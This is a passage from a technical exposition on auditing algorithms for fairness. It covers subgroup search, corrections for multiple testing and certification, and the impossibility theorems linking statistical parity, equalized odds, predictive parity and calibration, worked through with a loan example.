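To find the worst subgroup, an auditor can try to predict the system's decisions from protected attributes alone. Suppose the auditor guesses "selected" for every member of subgroup $G$ and "not selected" for everyone else. Let $b$ be the overall selection rate and $\pi$ the subgroup's share of the population.

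1. The system selects a share $b + \varepsilon(G)$ of the subgroup, so correct guesses of "selected" cover $\pi(b + \varepsilon(G))$ of the population.
2. The system selects $b - \pi(b + \varepsilon(G))$ of the population outside the subgroup. The rest of the outsiders, $1 - \pi - b + \pi(b + \varepsilon(G))$, are correct guesses of "not selected".
3. Adding the two gives the accuracy of the guesses:

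$$\pi b + (1-\pi)(1-b) + 2\pi\,\varepsilon(G).$$

The first two terms are the accuracy the guesser would expect if the decisions were unrelated to the subgroup. The last term is twice the weighted disparity. When the system selects half the population, the first two terms add up to 50% whatever the subgroup's size, so the most accurate guessing rule identifies the subgroup that the system favors most by weighted disparity. In the race and sex example, guessing "selected" only for black men is right 75% of the time, which is 50% plus twice the weighted disparity of 0.125. To find the subgroup that the system disfavors most, the auditor looks for the rule that best predicts refusals.

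At other selection rates, the result expected by chance depends on the subgroup's size. Hsu and colleagues therefore search among subgroups of one size at a time, while Kearns and colleagues use scores. For selection rates, each person's score would be their decision (1 or 0) minus the overall rate. In the loan example, the overall rate is 44%, so an approved applicant scores 0.56 and a refused one −0.44. The subgroup with the highest total has the largest weighted positive disparity. Repeating the search with the signs reversed finds the largest negative one. For false positive rates, the auditor uses the overall false positive rate in place of 44% and gives everyone with a positive label a score of zero.

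Machine learning has many methods for finding the rule with the highest total score, but none is guaranteed to find it quickly on every data set. Theorists call this task *agnostic learning*, because the learner does not assume that any rule in the class fits the data perfectly. Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing is equivalent to a weak form of the task, in which the learner only has to do somewhat better than guessing, so a fast auditor would give a fast learner. Under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, no algorithm can do either in a reasonable time on every data set, even for conjunctions or halfspaces.

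That result concerns the worst case. The equivalence holds separately for each data set, so if an ordinary method such as linear regression predicts the decisions well on the auditor's data, it also finds an unfair subgroup in that data. The auditor can then calculate that subgroup's disparity directly, without trusting the method that found it. If the regression finds nothing, an unfair subgroup may still exist, so the search cannot certify that the algorithm is fair.

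Kearns and colleagues used linear regression to train models on records of 1,994 American communities, predicting whether each was among the 30% with the most violent crime. They searched for unfair subgroups using 18 attributes, mostly about race. Whenever the search found a subgroup with an excessive disparity in false positive rates, the training penalized the model for it. The resulting models ranged from 21% error with no measured unfairness to 12% error with an unfairness score of 0.025, which corresponds to a 7-percentage-point disparity in a subgroup containing half of the low-crime communities. A model that always predicted low crime would have had 30% error. The researchers treated the 1,994 communities as the whole population, so the experiment does not show which disparities were larger than chance would produce.

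### When the data follow a bell curve

Although auditing is hard on the worst possible data, it may be easier on well-behaved data. Hsu and colleagues studied attributes that follow independent normal distributions and subgroups that are halfspaces. Their algorithm searches only subgroups that contain exactly half of the population, and it can find one almost as unfair as the worst of them. The data and time it needs grow as a power of the number of attributes, and the exponent rises as the auditor asks for more precision.

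For halfspaces of any size, they prove that the problem is still hard even with normally distributed data. The proof uses a system that approves and refuses people in narrow alternating stripes along a secret direction, which is a particular weighted sum of the attributes. Someone who knows the direction can immediately find an unfair halfspace. To anyone else the decisions look like coin flips, and distinguishing them from real coin flips would solve *learning with errors*, a problem that cryptographers believe to be intractable. If so, an auditor with limited computing time cannot reliably find an unfair subgroup, or even determine whether one exists.

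These results matter most when there are dozens of attributes. Race, sex and age bands are not normally distributed, and they form few enough combinations to check them all. Cherian and Candès list 48 combinations for COMPAS, and their audit takes under half a second on a laptop. Hsu and colleagues consider conjunctions more natural for auditing than halfspaces and suggest them for future work.

### Weighting by size hides small groups

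Multiplying a disparity by the group's share of the population can rank groups in the opposite order from the one an auditor would want. A subgroup with 2% of the population and a 30-point disparity scores 0.006, while a group with half the population and a 2-point disparity scores 0.010. With a limit of 0.008, the auditor would flag the 2-point disparity and ignore the 30-point one. With a limit of 0.02, a 2% subgroup could never break the rule, because even a 100-point disparity would score exactly 0.02.

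Small groups give noisier estimates, but weighting by share overcorrects for this because the standard error of a group's rate is inversely proportional to the square root of its size. In an audit of 10,000 people with a selection rate of 44%, the 2% subgroup has 200 members, and its 30-point disparity gives a $z$ of about 8.6. The 2-point disparity in the large group gives a $z$ of about 4.0. Both would be hard to explain by chance, and the evidence is stronger for the small subgroup.

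Ferrara and colleagues replace the limit on the weighted score with a test for each subgroup. They compare the subgroup's selection rate with everyone else's and count the people selected and refused on each side. If all four counts are at least 30, they use a Wald test. Otherwise they use a Bayesian method:

1. Start with one imaginary person in each of the four cells, which stands for having almost no prior knowledge. This is called a *flat prior*.
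2. Add the real counts, and draw thousands of plausible sets of rates that fit the result.
3. Calculate the gap in selection rates for each draw, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps. This is a *credible interval*.
4. Reject parity if the interval does not contain zero.

The two methods can give very different intervals for small subgroups. Ferrara and colleagues audited a model that predicts high incomes on the Adult data. The intervals below are in percentage points.

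| Subgroup | People | Wald interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18 of "other" race | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to 48.8 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to 4.1 | −17.6 to 17.6 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

The Wald interval for the two girls is far too narrow. The system selected neither of them, so the estimated variance is zero and the interval has zero width. A bootstrap interval has zero width too.

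The Bayesian interval better reflects how little two people can show, but the flat prior affects it. The prior acts like adding one selected person and one refused person to the data, which raises the girls' estimated selection rate from 0% to 25%, above the rate of about 20% for everyone else. When selection is rare, a flat prior therefore makes tiny groups look better treated than they were. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) raises a similar concern that, in an earlier fairness measure with this type of prior, the prior determines the result when there are many protected attributes.

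Ferrara and colleagues also compared their tests with a fixed 10-point limit on 20 random splits of the COMPAS and Adult data. For some small groups, the limit reported violations where the intervals included zero. For one small COMPAS group, the limit reported a violation in about half of the splits, while the test gave the same result in every split. For a large Adult group, the limit missed a gap that the test detected. No single limit on the size-weighted score could reproduce the test's results. The comparisons can't show which method is right because nobody knows the true disparities.

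The switch at 30 makes little difference. Across all splits of the Adult data, the number of violations was 1,159 with the switch at 1 and between 1,096 and 1,098 at every setting from 10 to 1,000. An auditor could use the Bayesian test for nearly every group and get almost the same number of flags.

Some groups are too small for either test. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that when a system turns down 90% of the population, a group needs at least 35 members before the audit can show a disadvantage, even if all of them are refused. Their procedure also tests for exact parity, so in a large group it will flag a disparity too small to matter. It tests each subgroup at the 5% level without adjusting for the number of subgroups.

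### False flags add up

An auditor who tests 100 fair subgroups at the 5% level should expect about five false flags. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is over 99%. Auditors commonly limit such errors by controlling one of two rates. The *family-wise error rate* is the chance of making even one false claim in the whole audit, and the *false discovery rate* is the expected share of the audit's claims that are false.

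The simplest way to control the family-wise error rate is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 100 subgroups and an overall level of 5%, each test uses a level of 0.05%, and the one-sided cut-off rises from 1.645 to 3.29. This is stricter than necessary when subgroups overlap, as "women" and "women under 25" do, because the errors in their estimates tend to be correlated.

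Cherian and Candès control the family-wise error rate for certificates and the false discovery rate for flags, because they consider a false certificate worse than a false flag.

### Certifying many subgroups

For certificates, Cherian and Candès calculate bounds on the disparities of all the subgroups that are correct together with a chosen probability. The method uses the bootstrap:

1. Draw a new audit set of the same size by sampling people from the real one with replacement.
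2. For each subgroup, measure how far the disparity in the new set is from the disparity in the real set.
3. Scale these differences by group size, and keep only the largest.
4. Repeat this several hundred times, and find the value that the largest difference stays below in, say, 95% of the repetitions.
5. Use that value to set the margin of error for every subgroup.

The margin allows for the worst subgroup in each repetition, so it covers all subgroups at once. It also accounts for overlap, since overlapping subgroups share many resampled people.

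Step 3 includes scaling because the disparities of very small groups vary so much that they would otherwise set the margin for every group. In the simplest version, Cherian and Candès multiply each difference by the square of the group's share of the population. This makes the margins far too wide for small groups. A group with 5% of the population gets a margin 100 times as wide as a group with 50%, although its ordinary standard error is only about three times as large.

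The rescaled version also divides each difference by an estimate of how much it normally varies. For groups above a minimum share that the auditor chooses (1% in the examples), the margins then shrink with group size at the same rate as ordinary standard errors. Below that minimum, the margins widen faster as groups get smaller. In exchange, the margins for the largest groups are slightly wider.

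They tested both versions on simulated data. The audited quantity was the squared error of a numerical prediction, and the subgroups were intervals of an input variable. All the bounds were supposed to hold at once in 90% of audits. "Power" is the share of subgroups truly within the tolerance that the audit certified. It is given for the looser of the two tolerances they tried.

| People in the audit set | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
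|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bounds correct, simple version | 84% | 83% | 86% | 90% | 91% |
| All bounds correct, rescaled version | 84% | 81% | 85% | 89% | 88% |
| Power, simple version | 4% | 8% | 15% | 26% | 38% |
| Power, rescaled version | 15% | 27% | 43% | 61% | 74% |

Rescaling at least roughly doubles the power, with little loss of reliability. But its error rate is above the target in small audits. With 200 people, the rescaled version made at least one false claim in 19% of the simulations, instead of the target 10%. Cherian and Candès call the gap at small sample sizes minimal, which understates it. A simpler version that gives only a yes or no for each subgroup made false claims in 15% to 17% of audits with up to 400 people when every subgroup was exactly at the tolerance.

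Another simulation audited whether a predicted range contained the true value, a yes-or-no quantity that is closer to a selection rate. The rescaled version certified only 5.5% of the eligible subgroups with 1,600 people, mainly because many subgroups were only slightly above the required 90%.

Certifying selection rates also takes a lot of data. Suppose 100 non-overlapping subgroups of equal size all have a true selection rate of 44%, and the tolerance is 5 points from the overall rate. If the auditor tests only one subgroup, an 80% chance of certifying it requires about 850 of its members. A Bonferroni correction for testing all 100 raises this to about 2,060 per subgroup, or 206,000 people in total.

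The correction is necessary when the auditor publishes a list of the subgroups that passed, because any entry could be false. It is unnecessary when the auditor issues a single certificate for the whole system only if every subgroup passes, just as a certificate for equalized odds needs no correction when both gaps have to pass. However, one inconclusive subgroup then blocks the certificate.

### Flagging many subgroups

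To flag subgroups, Cherian and Candès use the *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure*. The auditor calculates a p-value for each of the $m$ subgroups, testing whether its disparity exceeds the tolerance, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. For a chosen rate $\alpha$, the auditor finds the largest $k$ such that the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $k\alpha/m$, and flags the subgroups with the $k$ smallest p-values.

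Suppose ten subgroups have the p-values 0.001, 0.004, 0.016, 0.019, 0.024, 0.040, 0.21, 0.38, 0.55 and 0.83, and $\alpha$ is 5%. The cut-offs are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020, 0.025, 0.030 and so on. The fifth p-value is the last one below its cut-off, so the auditor flags the first five subgroups, including the third, even though 0.016 is above 0.015. Without a correction the auditor would flag six subgroups, and with Bonferroni only two.

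A hypothetical audit shows how much each rule reduces power. An auditor tests whether the disparity in each of 100 subgroups exceeds a tolerance of 5 percentage points. Each subgroup has 200 people, and each estimated disparity has a standard error of 3.5 points. The true disparity is 15 points in ten of the subgroups and exactly 5 points in the other 90.

| Rule | Cut-off for $z$ | Chance of flagging each of the ten | Expected false flags |
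|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.645 | 89% | 4.5 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% | about 2.8 | about 53% | about 0.25 |
| Bonferroni at 5% | 3.29 | 33% | under 0.05 |

With Benjamini-Hochberg, the disparity cut-off falls as more subgroups have small p-values, so it would be lower if 30 subgroups had 15-point disparities than if only one did. If no subgroup truly exceeds the tolerance, every flag is false. The false discovery rate is then the chance of issuing any flag, as Tang and colleagues point out, so the procedure limits that chance as a family-wise correction would.

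The guarantee is about an average over many audits, so in a particular audit that flags ten groups, more than 5% of the flags may well be false. Cherian and Candès prove that the guarantee holds in large samples, however the subgroups overlap, if the target is known in advance and the audited quantity is a yes or a no. For other quantities, their proof requires subgroups that share no members. The proof does not cover a target estimated from the audit set, such as the overall selection rate, although they expect the procedure to work there too.

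Their simulations support this. They audited income predictions for 89 combinations of age, race and sex in California survey data, 1,000 times at each sample size, with a target rate of 10%. False flags averaged between 1.4% and 4.5% when the auditor compared each group's error rate with a fixed 50%, and at most 0.5% when the auditor compared it with the estimated population average. Cherian and Candès explain that the rates are low because few subgroups are exactly at the tolerance. But the published comparison covers only false flags, and an audit that rarely flagged any group would also produce few of them.

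Control of the false discovery rate also depends on the choice of test. Tang and colleagues combine Benjamini-Hochberg with several tests, including their two sensitive early-warning tests. They claim no such control for those two, because the scores are not valid p-values at the limit of the tolerance. An auditor can use them to make a screening list, but cannot promise that only 5% of the flags will be false.

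### Testing subgroups that the data suggested

These corrections assume that the auditor listed the subgroups before looking at the decisions. If the auditor uses a regression to find the worst subgroup and then tests that subgroup on the same people, the result will look significant even for a fair system.

For example, suppose a system approves 44% of 2,000 applicants at random, and the auditor has 18 attributes unrelated to the decisions. A linear regression of the decisions on these attributes will fit some of the noise. If the auditor splits the applicants in half by predicted approval, the top half's selection rate will typically be about 7 percentage points higher than the bottom half's. The usual test then gives a $z$ of about 3.3 and a p-value of about 0.001. With more data, the spurious gap and its standard error would both shrink, so $z$ would stay about the same.

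In principle, the bootstrap bounds can cover every subgroup the search could have found, even if there are infinitely many, but the auditor would have to repeat the hard search for the worst subgroup in each of several hundred resampled data sets. Cherian and Candès consider this feasible only for simple classes such as intervals and rectangles. For richer classes, they recommend splitting the audit set. The auditor looks for subgroups in one part, for example by fitting a decision tree and treating the cases at the end of each branch as a subgroup, then tests only those subgroups on the other part, where chance patterns from the first part would reappear only by coincidence.

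Splitting the data makes each test less precise. If the auditor keeps only half of the loan applicants for testing, the standard error of the gap grows by about 40%, and the $z$ of 5.4 for selection rates would typically fall to about 3.8. The auditor also has to settle on one split, because trying several and reporting the one with the most flags brings back the original problem.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, applied this approach to a model that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. They clustered 22,263 images using the model's predictions and features from a separate image model. They then assigned 22,281 other images to the resulting 15 subgroups and compared each subgroup with the rest of these images, using a Bonferroni correction.

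| | Groups from patient and image records | Discovered subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| Range of accuracy | 80% to 94% | 61% to 92% |
| Range of true positive rate | 39% to 60% | 10% to 98% |
| Groups with a significantly different accuracy | 8 of 17 | 11 of 15 |
| Groups with a significantly different true positive rate | 6 of 17 | 7 of 15 |

The discovered subgroups had much larger disparities, and some were medically meaningful. In one subgroup of mostly men with a high body mass index, the model found only 10% of the enlarged hearts. Another contained many patients with pacemakers.

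However, splitting protects only against chance. The subgroup with the lowest accuracy had a true positive rate of 98% and a false positive rate of 98%, and its images mainly had in common that the model had rated them positive. The clustering used the model's predictions, so a subgroup like this will have a high selection rate in any new data too. It may help doctors see where the model is unreliable, but it is not evidence of discrimination against any kind of patient. An auditor looking for discrimination should follow Kearns and colleagues and define subgroups only by protected attributes. Bissoto and colleagues also could not describe several of their subgroups by any recorded characteristic, which makes it hard to say who is affected.

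### Searching under equalized odds

An audit of equalized odds needs two tests for each subgroup, so 48 subgroups require 96 tests. Each test also has less data. Suppose the auditor divides group B in the loan example into ten equal subgroups with the same rates as the whole group. Each has 100 applicants, 30 of whom would repay. The standard error is 4.9 points for the selection rate, 4.8 for the false positive rate and 7.3 for the true positive rate. Under the rule of Ferrara and colleagues, the auditor could use the Wald test for selection rates but would need the Bayesian method for true positive rates, because the system approves 24 of the 30 who would repay and refuses 6.

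To flag subgroups, Cherian and Candès run Benjamini-Hochberg on all the p-values together and flag a subgroup if either of its tests rejects. This limits the share of rejections that are false, but the share of flagged subgroups that are fair can be higher. Suppose ten unfair subgroups fail both tests and one fair subgroup fails one test by chance. Then 1 of the 21 rejections (about 5%) is false, but 1 of the 11 flagged subgroups (about 9%) is fair. To limit the share of flagged subgroups that are fair, the auditor can double the smaller of each subgroup's two p-values and run the procedure on those doubled values, one per subgroup.

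For certificates, they run the bootstrap separately for the two error rates and give each run half of the total allowed chance of error. A single subgroup would not need this split, because it is certified only if it passes both tests. With many subgroups, one may have an unequal true positive rate and another an unequal false positive rate, and each run adds its own chance of wrongly certifying one of them.

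The search may also find different subgroups, because it looks for attributes that predict decisions among people with the same label. In the loan example, the system approves 80% of the applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would default. In a subgroup where only 10% would repay, the same rates give a selection rate of 26%, which is 18 points below the overall rate of 44%. A search for unequal selection rates would find this subgroup, but a search for unequal error rates would not. If the system instead approved 44% of another subgroup by lottery, that subgroup's selection rate would match the overall rate. However, its true positive rate would be 36 points below the overall one, and its false positive rate would be 24 points above.

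Even the two conditions of equalized odds can fail in different subgroups. Among the 15 X-ray subgroups, Bissoto and colleagues found significantly different true positive rates in 7 and significantly different false positive rates in 10. Lower statistical power probably explains part of the gap between these counts. Only about 15% of the images showed an enlarged heart, so the true positive rates were calculated from far fewer images than the false positive rates.

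## Why both metrics cannot hold when base rates differ

The loan system in the running example treats applicants with the same label alike, and it still selects 12 points fewer people from group B. That gap follows from arithmetic. The people a system selects from a group are some of those with a positive label plus some of those with a negative label. If $p$ is the group's base rate, $T$ its true positive rate and $F$ its false positive rate, then its selection rate is

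$$s = pT + (1-p)F.$$

For group A this is $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 50\%$, and for group B it is $0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 38\%$. Under equalized odds, $T$ and $F$ are the same in both groups, so subtracting one group's equation from the other's leaves

$$s_A - s_B = (p_A - p_B)(T - F).$$

In the example, this is $0.2 \times 0.6$, or 12 points.

A product is zero only if one of its factors is zero. A system that meets equalized odds can therefore meet statistical parity only if the base rates are equal or $T = F$. When $T = F$, the system approves people who would default as often as people who would repay. The proof does not depend on how the decisions are made, so it applies to a loan officer as much as to software.

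The selection gap also grows as the system improves. A lender with perfect foresight has $T = 1$ and $F = 0$, so its gap equals the 20-point difference in base rates.

Defrance and De Bie (2023), in *Maximal Fairness*, worked out which combinations of seven criteria a classifier can meet when two groups have different base rates, and they list statistical parity with equalized odds as possible. Their equations imply $T = F$ for this combination, so the classifier does no better than a lottery. The combination passes their formal test because a lottery can have any selection rate. But they also argue that a combination should not count if it prevents the classifier from being useful, and by that standard they should have listed this one as impossible.

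### Equalizing selection rates instead

Suppose the lender lowers group B's cut-off to raise the group's selection rate to 50%. The system then approves 270 of the 300 applicants who would repay and 230 of the 700 who would default.

| | Group A | Group B, original system | Group B, parity system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 50% | 38% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 33% |
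| Share of the selected who would repay | 80% | 63% | 54% |

The parity system passes an audit of selection rates, but its true and false positive rates are now 10 and 13 percentage points higher in group B than in group A. With 2,000 applicants, chance is unlikely to explain either gap ($z$ is 3.7 and 4.9). Of the 120 extra loans, 30 go to people who would repay and 90 to people who would default.

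A better model could not have avoided this. Only 300 people in group B would repay, so to approve 500, the lender has to include at least 200 who would default. The false positive rate in group B is therefore at least 29%, compared with 20% in group A.

The lender could still meet one of the two conditions of equalized odds. If it approved 240 of group B's repayers and 260 of its defaulters, group B's selection rate and true positive rate would match group A's, but its false positive rate would be 37%, against 20% for group A.

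Bargh and colleagues explain the conflict with a graph that has the false positive rate on one axis and the true positive rate on the other. If a group's selection rate must equal $q$, its two error rates have to lie on the line

$$T = \frac{q}{p} - \frac{1-p}{p}\,F.$$

The slope depends only on the base rate, and is −1 for group A's line and about −2.3 for group B's. Because the slopes differ, the lines cross only once, at $T = F = q$ (here 50%), which is on the diagonal that describes random guessing. A system that does better than guessing must therefore put the two groups at different points.

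When base rates differ, an informative system with exactly equal selection rates must therefore have unequal error rates, and an auditor can know this without measuring the error rates. Bargh and colleagues raise the point because a framework from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, for assessing profiling algorithms, recommends comparing each group's share of the people selected with its share of the population. They prove that this comparison is equivalent to statistical parity. They add that an organisation that needs to satisfy both metrics must select people at random. This is true if the rates must be exactly equal, but auditors usually allow a tolerance.

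### Splitting a selection gap into its sources

When the error rates differ too, the selection gap has three parts:

$$s_A - s_B = (p_A - p_B)(T_B - F_B) + p_A(T_A - T_B) + (1-p_A)(F_A - F_B).$$

We can derive this by writing out $s_A - s_B$ using the formula for each group's selection rate, then adding and subtracting $p_A T_B + (1-p_A)F_B$, which is the selection rate group A would have with group B's error rates. The first term of the resulting formula is the part of the gap that comes from base rates, and the other two terms are the part that comes from unequal treatment of people with the same label.

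For the parity system, the base-rate term is $0.2 \times 0.571$, or 11.4 points. The difference in true positive rates contributes −5 points and the difference in false positive rates −6.4, so the three terms sum to zero. The system equalizes selection rates by selecting group B's applicants at higher rates than the other group's applicants with the same label, which offsets the difference in base rates.

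The gap can be split in more than one way. Using group A's error rates in the base-rate term and group B's base rate in the other two gives 12, −3 and −9 points. An auditor who reports how much of a gap "comes from base rates" should say which split they used.

### What a tolerance allows

The split also shows how far a tolerance can relax the conflict. Suppose the gaps in selection rates, true positive rates and false positive rates must all be at most δ. The base-rate term equals the selection gap minus the two error-rate terms. The selection gap is at most δ in size, and the error-rate terms together are at most δ because their weights add up to one. Hence

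$$|p_A - p_B| \cdot |T_B - F_B| \le 2\delta.$$

The other version of the split gives the same limit for group A. With a tolerance of 5 points and the example's base rates, the true and false positive rates can differ by at most 0.5 within each group. The loan system's difference is 0.6, so no adjustment that keeps its accuracy can bring all three gaps within 5 points.

A less accurate system can reach the limit exactly. If the lender approved 75% of repayers and 25% of defaulters in group A, and 80% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in group B, the selection rates would be 50% and 45%, and every gap would be 5 points. The lender would then make 520 mistakes on the 2,000 applicants instead of 400.

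Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove the same inequality in a more general form and show what it costs to keep the error rates exactly equal. If a system meets equalized odds and its selection gap is at most $\Delta$, its share of wrong decisions is at least

$$\min(p,\,1-p)\left(1 - \frac{\Delta}{|p_A - p_B|}\right),$$

where $p$ is the base rate of everyone together. For the loans, a 5-point selection gap means at least $0.4 \times 0.75 = 30\%$ wrong decisions, or 600 mistakes. Refusing everybody would produce 800.

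They also describe how ignoring the system for a random share of people can shrink the selection gap while preserving equalized odds. If the lender refused a random 7 in 12 applicants without looking at their applications, the true and false positive rates would fall to 33% and 8% in both groups. The selection gap would fall from 12 points to 5, but it is hard to see whom this would help.

The limit depends heavily on the data. The table shows the limit at the base-rate gaps that Matsui Smola and Smola report for three common data sets.

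| Data and groups | Base-rate gap | Largest $T - F$ with a 2-point tolerance | Largest $T - F$ with a 5-point tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, men and women | 19.9 points | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| COMPAS, black and white defendants | 13.2 points | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| California survey, white and non-white people | 8.6 points | 0.47 | No limit |

With a 5-point tolerance, the California base rates put no cap on accuracy, because $T - F$ can never exceed 1.

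These limits apply to the true rates. An auditor who wants to *certify* all three gaps from a sample needs smaller observed gaps, to allow for sampling error. With the standard errors of the loan example, the observed gaps could be at most 1.4 points for selection rates, 0.2 for true positive rates and 1.1 for false positive rates. With these figures in the split, $T_B - F_B$ can be at most about 0.1, so an audit of 2,000 people could certify both metrics only for a system that barely predicts repayment.

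### Conflicts with predictive parity

Predictive parity conflicts with both metrics as well, but the exceptions are different.

| Requirements, when base rates differ | When a system can meet them exactly |
|---|---|
| Statistical parity and equalized odds | Only if $T = F$ |
| Equalized odds and predictive parity | Only if the system selects nobody with a negative label, or nobody with a positive one |
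| Statistical parity and predictive parity | Possible, with unequal true positive rates |
| Statistical parity, predictive parity and an equal share of positive labels among the people rejected | Never |

To compare equalized odds with predictive parity, let $V$ be the share of selected people who have a positive label. The selected people consist of $pT$ with a positive label and $(1-p)F$ with a negative one, as shares of the whole group, so the odds that a selected person has a positive label are

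$$\frac{V}{1-V} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{T}{F}.$$

Chouldechova rearranges this into a formula for the false positive rate:

$$F = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-V}{V} \cdot T.$$

Equalized odds makes $T/F$, the ratio of the true to the false positive rate, the same in both groups. In the loan example it is 4. Multiplying it by the base-rate odds, which are 1 in group A and 3/7 in group B, gives odds of repayment among borrowers of 4 and 1.7, or repayment rates of 80% and 63%. To raise group B's rate to 80% without changing its true positive rate, the lender would have to approve only 60 of the group's 700 defaulters, a false positive rate of 9% against group A's 20%. With the COMPAS base rates that Chouldechova reports, 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, predictive parity forces the ratio of false to true positive rates to be 1.6 times as high for black defendants as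 for white defendants.

Matsui Smola and Smola point out that the formula leaves two exceptions, $T = 0$ and $F = 0$. A system with $F = 0$ need not be perfect. Suppose a lender approves half of the repayers in each group and no defaulters. It meets equalized odds, and because everyone it approves repays, it also meets predictive parity. But among the people it refuses, 33% in group A would have repaid, compared with 18% in group B.

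Statistical parity and predictive parity *can* hold together. If the selection rate $s$ and the share $V$ are equal across groups, then so is their product, which is the share of the group that is both selected and positive. That product is also $pT$, so

$$p_A T_A = p_B T_B.$$

The group with the lower base rate must have the higher true positive rate. For instance, the lender could approve 240 repayers and 60 defaulters from each group. In both groups, the selection rate would be 30% and 80% of approved applicants would repay, but someone who would repay would have a 48% chance of getting a loan in group A and an 80% chance in group B. Equal opportunity cannot also hold unless the system approves no repayers, because $T_A = T_B$ would otherwise require $p_A = p_B$.

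The pair also becomes impossible if the auditor requires $W$, the share of rejected people who have a positive label, to be equal across groups. Everyone with a positive label is either selected or rejected, so $p = sV + (1-s)W$. If $s$, $V$ and $W$ are equal across groups, the base rates must be equal too. Decisions unrelated to the labels are not a further exception, although *Machine learning fairness notions* lists them as one. If the lender chose by lottery, 50% of the people it selected would repay in group A and 30% in group B, so $V$ would differ.

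### Systems that produce scores

Kleinberg and colleagues prove a version of the conflict for systems that give each person a probability. They consider calibration within groups and two *balance* conditions, which are the score equivalent of equalized odds. One balance condition requires people with a positive label to have the same average score in both groups, and the other requires the same for people with a negative label. In their theorem, all three conditions can hold only if the base rates are equal or the data allow perfect prediction.

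The proof needs two steps. First, calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, because in every set of people with the same score, the total of the scores equals the number of positive labels. Second, let $x$ be the average score of people with a negative label and $y$ the average score of people with a positive one. By the balance conditions these are the same in both groups, so each group must satisfy

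$$(1-p)\,x + p\,y = p.$$

With base rates of 50% and 30%, the equations are $0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5$ and $0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3$. Their only solution is $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, so every negative person scores 0 and every positive person scores 1. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and have many solutions, including the useless one in which everyone's score is the base rate.

Equal average scores across groups, the score version of statistical parity, conflict with calibration whenever base rates differ. Calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate, so the averages must differ, even for a score that predicts perfectly.

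Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that the three conditions can hold approximately only if base rates are approximately equal or prediction is approximately perfect, but their theorem gives no simple rate. Matsui Smola and Smola show that, for a calibrated score whose average within each outcome class differs by at most δ between the groups, the average distance between a person's score and their outcome is at most $\delta / |p_A - p_B|$. With a 5-point tolerance and the example's base rates, this bound is 0.25. A score that gave everyone their group's base rate would be off by 0.5 on average in group A and 0.42 in group B.

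Within a given tolerance, a model can satisfy both statistical parity and equalized odds only if its accuracy is low enough, and both calibration and the balance conditions only if its accuracy is high enough. A lender that improves its model therefore makes the conflict with statistical parity harder to resolve and the conflict with calibration easier.

### Longer lists of criteria

Matsui Smola and Smola's main theorem concerns criteria that require the average of some quantity to be the same in both groups. It states that if the groups' data differ at all, then whatever finite list of these criteria a system satisfies, it violates another one. Unlike the proofs above, the theorem does not require unequal base rates.

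Take the share of each group in four score bands:

| Score | 0–25 | 25–50 | 50–75 | 75–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Group B | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% |

If scores are spread evenly within each band, the groups have the same average score and the same selection rate at a cut-off of 50. At a cut-off of 75, the rates are 25% and 10%. An auditor could also test that cut-off, but with finer bands the groups could still differ elsewhere. Each criterion is one equation that a group's shares across the bands must satisfy, and the shares must also add up to 100%. The groups can therefore always differ when there are at least two more bands than criteria.

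To rule out every difference in scores, the auditor needs equal rates at *every* cut-off. Matsui Smola and Smola show that this requirement amounts to statistical parity, equalized odds or a general form of calibration, depending on whom the auditor compares. They also show that when base rates differ, no two of these can hold together unless the score is useless or perfect. Statistical parity and calibration cannot hold together even then.

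The theorem is less of a problem for an audit of yes-or-no decisions than it seems. A group's table has four cells that add up to 100%, so three numbers determine it: the base rate, the true positive rate and the false positive rate. If all three are equal across groups, every oblivious criterion holds. According to the appendix, a short list of criteria is enough when the data take few values. The theorem matters for scores and for the features behind them, where a "violation" can simply mean that one group is older or works longer hours. Matsui Smola and Smola say that whether such a difference matters depends on the application.

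Their experiments suggest that many differences are also easy to find. They compared the groups' features using the list of criteria that captures the most variation in the data. Detecting at least 90% of the squared difference between the groups took 12 criteria for Adult, 2 for COMPAS and 30 for the California survey. A single criterion, built from the observed difference in one part of the data and measured on another, left little more than noise undetected. An auditor who searches for a difference and then tests it on fresh data will usually learn more than one who works through a standard list.

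### Does the conflict matter in practice?

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that researchers have given these theorems too much weight, because practitioners accept small gaps. They looked for systems whose false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values differ between groups by no more than a set tolerance. On a grid of whole percentage points covering all pairs of base rates, they counted 3,640 possible systems when these measures had to match exactly and 199,314 when they could differ by up to 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, they found solutions when base rates differed by up to 10 points, and in some cases 20.

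They then tried 32 combinations of prediction task and sensitive attribute from five real data sets. For each, they used a solver to look for a set of people, of any size, in which 30% had a negative label and all three gaps stayed within the tolerance. The solver found one in all but 3 of the 32 combinations. One of those 3 was a German-language exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones.

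This evidence is weaker than it appears. The solver had access to the labels, so its result shows that a suitable set of people exists, not that a model could pick them out from their features. Bell and colleagues leave the search for such a model to future work.

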